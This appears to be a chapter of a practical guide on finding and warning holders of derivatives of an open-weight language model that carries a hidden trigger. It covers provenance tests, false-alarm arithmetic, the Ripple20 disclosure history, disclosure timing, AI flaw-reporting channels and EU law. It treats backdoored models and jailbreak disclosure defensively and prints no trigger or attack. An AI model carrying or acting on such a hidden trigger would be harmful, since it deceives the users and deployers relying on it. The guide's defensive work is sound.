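A pair test compares one suspect model with one suspected base model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that needs only prompts and answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the suspected base and several control models unrelated to the suspect, then checks whether the suspect's answers match the base's more often than they match any control's, by a margin too large to be chance.

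The controls are necessary because unrelated models often agree. Most will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If support-bot gives the same next word as Llama for 60% of the prompts, that means little if it also agrees with unrelated models for 58%, but a lot if the highest figure for a control is 35%. (These percentages are invented.)

*Witness Overlap* (2026) applied this test to 176 language models. The test found 146 of 160 true derivatives (91%) and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. In another comparison, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the test found 89% of derivatives, and attributes the misses to resemblance to the parent that was too weak to stand out from the controls. That paper proposes a rival method, but its figure is close to the first.

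Neither figure isolates heavily fine-tuned models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) provides better evidence, from a test that the base model's developer can run. A model tends to memorize examples from late in training slightly better than those from early on. If the suspect model's token probabilities show the same pattern across the base's training examples, it probably descends from the base, because an unrelated model's probabilities should not reflect the order in which another developer shuffled its data.

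The researchers tried this on 41 published fine-tunes, 12 of OLMo models and 29 of Pythia models. For 37 of them, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was at most one in 100 million. The other four were all fine-tunes of the smallest size tested, 1.4 billion weights. For one of these, the probability was still at most one in 100,000.

The other three had changed so much that they predicted ordinary training text far worse than the base did, with average errors between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3. So heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's ancestry from this test, but in these cases it also badly damaged the model. The sample had only 41 models, so the miss rate for heavily tuned models remains very uncertain.

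The developer of a flawed model may have a record of its training order, but an outside investigator usually won't. For an endpoint that returns only text, *Stemma* (2026) proposes a pair test that requires detailed output from the base model but only ordinary answers from the suspect model. The test counts both unchanged and altered copies as related, regardless of the host's settings.

The fingerprint from the relay study would be a poor substitute for a pair test. *LLMmap* (2024) compared five fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B with the original, and one trained on medical data differed most from it. The paper concludes that broad fine-tuning can make a derivative behave like a model that was not used to develop the fingerprint.

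Even when a pair test correctly shows that two models are related, it doesn't show which came from which, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains. Two fine-tunes of the same base may also resemble each other. If a hobbyist's fine-tune of Qwen contains a hidden trigger, a firm's separate fine-tune of the same Qwen model might look related to it but contain none of the hobbyist's changes.

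The closest match may not be the model's actual base. *TokenPrint* (2026) examined five models trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The documented base was in the top two of the similarity ranking for all five, but came first for only one. An investigator should therefore test several plausible parents, including siblings and earlier versions, and compare release dates, since a model published before the flawed base can't descend from it.

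### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false leads when derivatives are rare. Suppose an investigator tests 2,000 endpoints, of which 100 serve a derivative of the flawed model. The test finds 90% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of the other endpoints. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 90 | 10 | 100 |
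| Other models | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Only 90 of the 185 flags (49%) are correct, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to the 1,900 endpoints that don't serve a derivative, while the 90% detection rate applies to just the 100 that do. If 20 of the 2,000 endpoints served a derivative, 18 flags would be correct and 99 wrong, lowering the correct share to 15%.

The investigator can improve these odds by using other evidence to narrow the list of endpoints before testing. If records of architecture or upload dates cut the list from 2,000 to 200 without removing any of the 100 derivatives, the same test gives 90 correct flags and five wrong ones, so about 95% of the flags are correct.

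Running a second test on the 185 flagged endpoints also helps. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 81 derivatives and five other models remain flagged, so 94% of the flags are right. However, the two tests together miss 19 derivatives, compared with 10 for the first test alone. In practice their errors may well overlap, since a shared tokenizer or similar training data could cause the same error in both. It is better to combine tests that use different evidence, such as one on answers and one on weights.

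A lower false-alarm rate would help most. If the rate of one in 2,400 from *Witness Overlap* applied here, the investigator would expect fewer than one false flag among the 1,900 other endpoints. But that rate is imprecise because it is based on a single error, and the study tested known models. Endpoints with unknown settings and hidden instructions could produce more false flags.

### From a flag to a finding

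A flag is enough reason to contact the operator, but not to announce what model it runs. Before naming the model publicly, the investigator should repeat the test on another day, with fresh reference answers and, where possible, the host's actual settings. The investigator should also keep the prompts, raw answers, dates and endpoint address so that someone else can check the result, even if the operator later replaces the model.

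The investigator can then ask the operator a specific question, such as whether it trained support-bot from a particular version of Llama. The operator can answer with a training record, a configuration file or the hash of the starting weights. If the model is confidential, the operator can compare the weights itself or let an independent specialist do so, and share only the result.

Cisco's standard for declaring that one model descends from another is a useful guide to how much evidence is enough. It requires official documentation that names the parent and explains how the developer derived the model from it, verification of the model files, or an authoritative third-party analysis. Similar answers, similar weights, a shared tokenizer or a suggestive name aren't enough by themselves. Cisco also counts formal distillation as descent, so an investigator tracing weights should check whether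 the evidence shows inherited weights or only distillation.

If an anonymous relay doesn't reply, the investigator may only ever have statistical evidence. The report should then say that the endpoint's answers are consistent with the flawed model, and give the test's error rates and the number of endpoints tested. An endpoint that passes may still be running the flawed model, because an operator can disguise the signals these tests rely on. A pass is weaker evidence when the operator has something to gain by hiding the model.

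A host can arrange in advance for others to check its claims about which model it runs. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a trusted auditor give each model its own secret list of words. When the model writes the short summary of its reasoning that some services display, it uses words from the list slightly more often than usual, and the auditor counts them. A successful check supports the claim that the named model wrote the summary, but it doesn't establish that the same model wrote the answer, since the host could use a different one for that.

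## Warning holders who cannot be listed and recording what remains unknown

An investigator who has searched the hub, written to the hosts and tested suspicious endpoints will still have missed some holders, such as a start-up that got its model from a student's laptop. The investigator can't contact these holders directly, but they can check their own files against a public notice if it contains details they can match.

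### A notice that strangers can use

A public notice needs more detail than a warning to a host, because its readers may not be able to ask questions. They may have only the notice and a folder of files with unhelpful names. Besides the names and file hashes that a developer would send to a host, the notice should include the hash of the tokenizer file, the text to search for in configuration and adapter files, and the release date of each affected version, so that holders can rule out older models. It should also tell them what to do until a repaired version is ready. An organisation can then check its files privately, as the tax agency did with Heron 8B.

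The flaw also needs a single name and reference number, which everyone who passes on the warning should repeat. Forescout Research Labs' *Concluding Project Memoria* describes an advisory from the medical-device company BD about infusion pumps affected by a set of flaws named NAME:WRECK. The advisory called the flaws "WRECK" and didn't link to the original research, so a hospital searching for the full name could have missed the advisory.

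The developer should post the notice on the model's official hub page. It should also post the same text on the pages of popular mirrors and declared derivatives, because people who got their copy from a mirror may never visit the official page. Trade associations and regulators should be asked to forward the notice, since a hospital association, for example, can reach hospitals the developer cannot identify.

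A short reply form lets holders report, without naming themselves, that they have fixed an affected model, still have one running or found nothing. The replies may point to places that the search missed. Nobody can calculate a response rate from them, because the number of people who should have replied is unknown.

### How researchers traced Ripple20

The best-documented search of this kind involved network software, not AI. In September 2019 the security company JSOF began studying a software library by Treck, a small firm whose code lets devices communicate over the internet. It found 19 vulnerabilities, named Ripple20, some of which let an attacker take control of a device remotely. JSOF's *19 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Amplified by the Supply Chain* estimates that they affected hundreds of millions of devices or more, including printers, infusion pumps and industrial controllers.

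Treck's customers could buy its library's source code, edit it and build it into their own products, much as developers do with an open-weight model. The library also had several other names, including Quadnet and KwikNet, and a Japanese company, Elmic, sold a version in Asia as Kasago.

At first JSOF got little response even from Treck. JSOF wrote to several companies it knew used the library, including HP and Intel, and they helped it reach Treck. Treck wouldn't share its client list, partly because of non-disclosure agreements, so it warned its clients itself and had a patch ready for them by the end of March 2020.

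The clients' own customers still had to be warned, which could get complicated. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, HP published one bulletin on products containing Treck's library and another on flaws it had inherited through Intel.

JSOF therefore built its own list of affected companies from public information and partners' tips. The US Department of Homeland Security gave it the names of 70 to 80 vendors that might be at risk, according to Dark Reading's *'Ripple20' Bugs Plague Enterprise, Industrial & Medical IoT Devices*. CERT/CC and its US government counterpart sent mass mailings to companies that JSOF couldn't reach. Elmic had stopped answering JSOF, which had even tried writing in Japanese. Japan's national coordination centre was able to reach Elmic.

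JSOF also worked out how to recognise the library from patterns in a device's network traffic. Forescout, a company that monitors devices on its customers' networks, searched its data on more than 12 million devices for these patterns and found more than 90,000 potentially vulnerable devices from over 50 vendors. JSOF wrote a script that other companies could run on their own networks, and warned that it wouldn't catch every case.

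The search continued after JSOF published its findings on 16 June 2020. The security company Tenable offered to help and identified another 34 vendors and 47 devices as potentially affected, according to its *Ripple20* (2020). One product on Tenable's list, Dell's iDRAC, turned out not to be vulnerable.

### How many vendors answered

CERT/CC kept a public list of vendors and last updated it in September 2022, more than two years after publication. Of its 85 entries, 24 are marked as affected (including Treck itself), 22 as not affected and 39 (46%) as unknown.

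These totals are less exact than they look. Elmic appears twice, as "affected" under its new name and "unknown" under its old one. For some vendors that never sent a statement, CERT/CC took the status from a public bulletin or another agency. Philips is listed as "not affected" because its one vulnerable product hadn't yet gone on sale.

Forescout Research Labs counted vendors' public responses to Ripple20 and five later studies of similar software. Of the 422 device vendors it identified as possibly using the vulnerable code, 81 (19%) had responded. Thirty-six said they were affected, 41 said they weren't, and four were still investigating. Of the 36, ten said they wouldn't provide patches and three were still working on them.

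Of the 422 vendors, 23 had released patches. That is 5.5% of the total, but 64% of the 36 that confirmed they were affected. The 5.5% figure makes the response look worse than it was, because some of the 422 probably didn't have the vulnerable code or had told their customers privately. The 64% figure leaves out any affected vendors that didn't confirm it.

### Where the comparison with models fails

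Treck had a list of paying customers, while the developer of an open-weight model usually has no such list. Treck's library could also be identified from ordinary network traffic, whatever product it was in. A language model inside an app can't be identified that way, so an outside investigator needs access to the app and enough of the model's answers for a statistical test.

A vendor could often repair its copy of Treck's code by replacing the faulty part and keeping its own additions, but the owner of a fine-tune has to retrain it on a repaired base. The retrained model may then behave differently in ways unrelated to the flaw.

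Changes to Treck's code could also weaken the vulnerabilities. Green Hills Software, whose network library came from Treck's, told CERT/CC that its improvements made the vulnerabilities' impact far less severe. Its engineers could establish this by examining the code, but someone who has fine-tuned a model can't read the weights that way and has to rely on tests.

In other respects, models are easier to trace and fix. Updating a device that contained Treck's library usually meant rewriting its built-in software, and some of the manufacturers had closed. A host can replace a model for thousands of customers at once, and exact copies of a published model can be identified by a known hash. The Ripple20 search is therefore a good guide to whom to ask, but its response rates can't be used to estimate how many holders of a model will answer.

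### When to make a flaw public

JSOF gave Treck the usual 90 days before publication, then extended this to more than 120 after some vendors asked for more time, several because of the pandemic. JSOF came to feel that some of these companies cared more about their brand than about patching.

Delaying the public notice gives holders who were warned privately time to fix their models, but it doesn't help the start-up with the student's copy, which will learn of the flaw only from that notice. Once the hosts and large vendors have had a fair chance to act, waiting longer just leaves the start-up exposed.

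Attackers can also learn where to look from a published warning. This is a bigger problem with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because an attacker can download the flawed version and practise on it without anyone noticing. If the flaw is a hidden trigger, the input that holders would use to test for it is the same input an attacker would use to exploit it.

A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the hashes and names but not the trigger. Anyone with an exact copy can then withdraw it without testing, because a matching hash proves it is the flawed model. People with a fine-tune do need the test, and can ask for it or send their model to a neutral laboratory. JSOF offered its script on request, and Forescout Research Labs shared its working attacks mostly in private, with vendors and coordination centres. An attacker can still pose as a worried customer to get the test.

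Keeping quiet altogether has worked badly before. In 2016 the security company Exodus Intelligence found a flaw in IPnet, network software owned by Wind River. The flaw was fixed but received no public reference number. Forescout Research Labs found it again in 2020 and spent months persuading Wind River to give it one. Once the finding was public, makers of infusion pumps, industrial controllers and gas turbines announced that their products were vulnerable. Forescout sells tools for finding such devices, so it benefits from publicity, but the manufacturers' own announcements support its case for disclosure.

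How long to wait should depend on whether secrecy protects anyone:

| Flaw | Private warning first? | What to leave out of the public notice |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger that attackers don't seem to know | Yes, for a few weeks | The trigger |
| A way past safeguards that is already on social media | No, publish at once | Working examples that aren't yet public |
| Any flaw that attackers are already using | No, warn hosts and the public on the same day | Details that only attackers need |
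| An error that needs no attacker, such as wrong drug doses | No, publish at once | Nothing |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. A team used to handling security flaws might keep a dosing error secret for 90 days out of habit, even though no attacker is involved and patients could be harmed every day.

If there is a private stage, the developer should set its end date at the start and publish early if the news leaks. A leak becomes more likely as the developer tells more companies, so it makes sense to begin with hosts and with vendors whose products could hurt someone.

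### A shared channel for AI flaws

Those disclosing the Ripple20 flaws could turn to established coordination centres. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may struggle even to report it to the developer, as Mindgard found when Moonshot didn't reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that 44% of vendors didn't mention AI in their policies. Another 39% dismissed AI-related reports or offered no way to submit them. Acceptance was low, at 27% for jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and 17% for hallucinations (made-up answers). A vendor with such a policy might reject a report that its product had inherited a flaw from its base model.

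In 2025 the MIT graduate student Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed a shared system for reporting AI flaws. According to MIT News, which quotes a report in *Wired*, they wanted a standard reporting form, support from large AI companies for outside researchers who report flaws, and a way to share information about flaws between providers. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* notes that the form would come with rules for acting in good faith.

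The third measure matters most for derivatives. A researcher who finds a hidden trigger in one company's chatbot may not know that the chatbot came from an open-weight model, or that ten other companies use the same model. If the researcher tells only the first company, the other ten will not learn of the trigger.

Researchers have since built a reporting website called FLARE-AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* identifies the problems that prompted it: reporting channels are hard to find, they don't exchange information, and the person who found the flaw has to distribute the report.

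According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, anyone can fill in FLARE-AI's form, which produces a machine-readable report. The user can have the report sent to model developers, model-hosting platforms, government agencies, incident databases or a neutral coordinator, such as the university institute that runs CERT/CC. The recipient can fix the flaw or coordinate the affected vendors' response.

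This makes it much easier to tell several known parties at once, but FLARE-AI can't identify unknown holders. If a report names only a product, the recipient can't use it to trace related models. Anyone filling in the form should add the base model's name, version and file hashes, if they know them.

Getting a report to a developer also remains difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Until that changes, a researcher whose report goes unanswered should take it to a coordinator and to the largest hosts.

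### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, which it calls products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that stewards of open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop such products. Most of the Act's other rules start in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

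These reports create a record, but they will miss many flaws. The law firm Freshfields explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence of malicious use. If a researcher discovers a trigger that nobody has used, this rule does not require the manufacturer to report it.

The record will not be a public list of affected products either. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, points out that a register of unfixed weaknesses would be a valuable target for attackers.

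The duty to report depends on what a manufacturer knows. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited vulnerabilities, but a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, even for a product they no longer support. A public notice with evidence of real attacks might therefore oblige a manufacturer to report if it knows its product contains the model. This is another reason for a notice to include identifiers and state clearly whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

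The Act as adopted in 2024 contains two further duties that could help. A manufacturer must inform affected users about an actively exploited vulnerability. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell whoever makes or maintains that component. If regulators treat a model as a component, its developer will hear from some of the manufacturers that use it, but this reporting duty doesn't by itself require the developer to warn the others.

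The 2024 text defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, but whether a flaw in a model's behaviour counts is open to interpretation. A hidden trigger that makes a coding tool leak passwords seems to fit. A tendency to get drug doses wrong probably doesn't, unless an attacker can bring it about. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, and the answer may depend on what an attacker gains. A manufacturer that is unsure should get legal advice before it faces the 24-hour deadline.

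The EU's AI Act deals more directly with products built on a model. As adopted in 2024, Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. This documentation describes a model's capabilities and limits, so a serious flaw arguably belongs in it. But the article doesn't require developers to keep a list of the companies that use their models.

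The same text exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The duty is therefore weakest for many of the models whose users are hardest to find. Anyone relying on these provisions should check the current versions of both Acts.

### A worked record

Suppose that the developer of Heron 8B, the invented model with a hidden trigger, has spent six weeks looking for derivatives. It has searched the hub, asked four hosts, written to software vendors and published a notice. Its record might look like this (all the figures are invented):

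| Where | What the developer found | Who acknowledged the warning | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub pages that name Heron or a descendant | 214 models | The publishers of 61 models | Who downloaded them |
| Hosts A, B and C | 1,240 derivatives in 410 accounts | 362 accounts (88%) | Whether the other 48 read it, and which copies run elsewhere |
| Host D | No reply after two reminders | Nobody | How many derivatives and accounts it has |
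| Products and devices | Nine vendors that use Heron | All nine | Vendors that didn't answer or don't know |
| Self-hosted copies | 37 anonymous replies to the notice | No percentage possible | The total |

The 88% is 362 divided by 410. It describes only accounts at the three hosts that replied, so a press release claiming that "88% of Heron derivatives" had been dealt with would be wrong.

It would be wrong even for those three hosts, because accounts have different numbers of derivatives. If one of the 48 silent accounts has 300 derivatives and each of the others has at least one, the accounts that replied have at most 893 of the 1,240, or 72%. The developer could ask the hosts how many derivatives the silent accounts have and report both percentages.

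The claim would also leave out Host D, which might have five derivatives or 5,000, and all self-hosted copies, which get no percentage because their total is unknown. The tax agency's 13 derivatives are self-hosted, apart from any that a supplier runs at a host. If the agency repaired them without replying to the notice, they would never appear in the record, even though the warning had worked.

The rows can't be added up either, because a model with a hub page may also run at Host A, and one company may have accounts at two hosts.

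An acknowledgement shows only that somebody answered, so the developer should also keep separate counts of accounts that have tested their derivatives and accounts that have repaired or withdrawn them. A fair summary would be: "Three of the four hosts we asked have replied. At those three, 362 of 410 affected accounts have acknowledged our warning. We don't know how many copies exist elsewhere."

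### What a reviewer should ask for

A regulator, auditor or customer may have to decide whether a search like this is good enough. The developer of an open-weight model can't prove that it has found every derivative, so a reviewer shouldn't ask for that. A search is finished when the developer has tried every reasonable source, followed up the answers and written down what it still doesn't know. Before accepting this, the reviewer should ask for:

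1. **The search terms.** These should include the affected versions, their file hashes and every name that the developer looked for, including those of mirrors and compressed copies.
2. **The depth of the search.** The developer should have looked for derivatives of derivatives until a full round found nothing new, and recorded the date of each round.
3. **Everyone it asked.** The list should include those that never replied, with the dates of the reminders. If the record had left out Host D, the search would have looked complete.
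4. **The numbers behind each percentage.** "88%" is acceptable only next to "362 of 410 accounts at three hosts".
5. **Separate counts for each stage.** Finding a holder, getting a reply, testing the model and repairing it are different achievements.
6. **The evidence for each "not affected".** A training record that names another base is strong evidence. A vendor's bare denial is weaker, and silence is no evidence at all.
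7. **A list of unresolved cases.** Each should have a person responsible for it and a date for the next attempt.
8. **A public notice that works.** The reviewer can give it to an engineer who took no part in the search, along with a renamed copy of the flawed model and an adapter trained on it. If the engineer can't identify both, other strangers won't manage it either.
9. **A plan for late news.** Forescout Research Labs often came across vendors' advisories months after publication, and only because it was still looking. Someone should keep the contact address open, check for new mirrors and correct the record when Host D finally replies.
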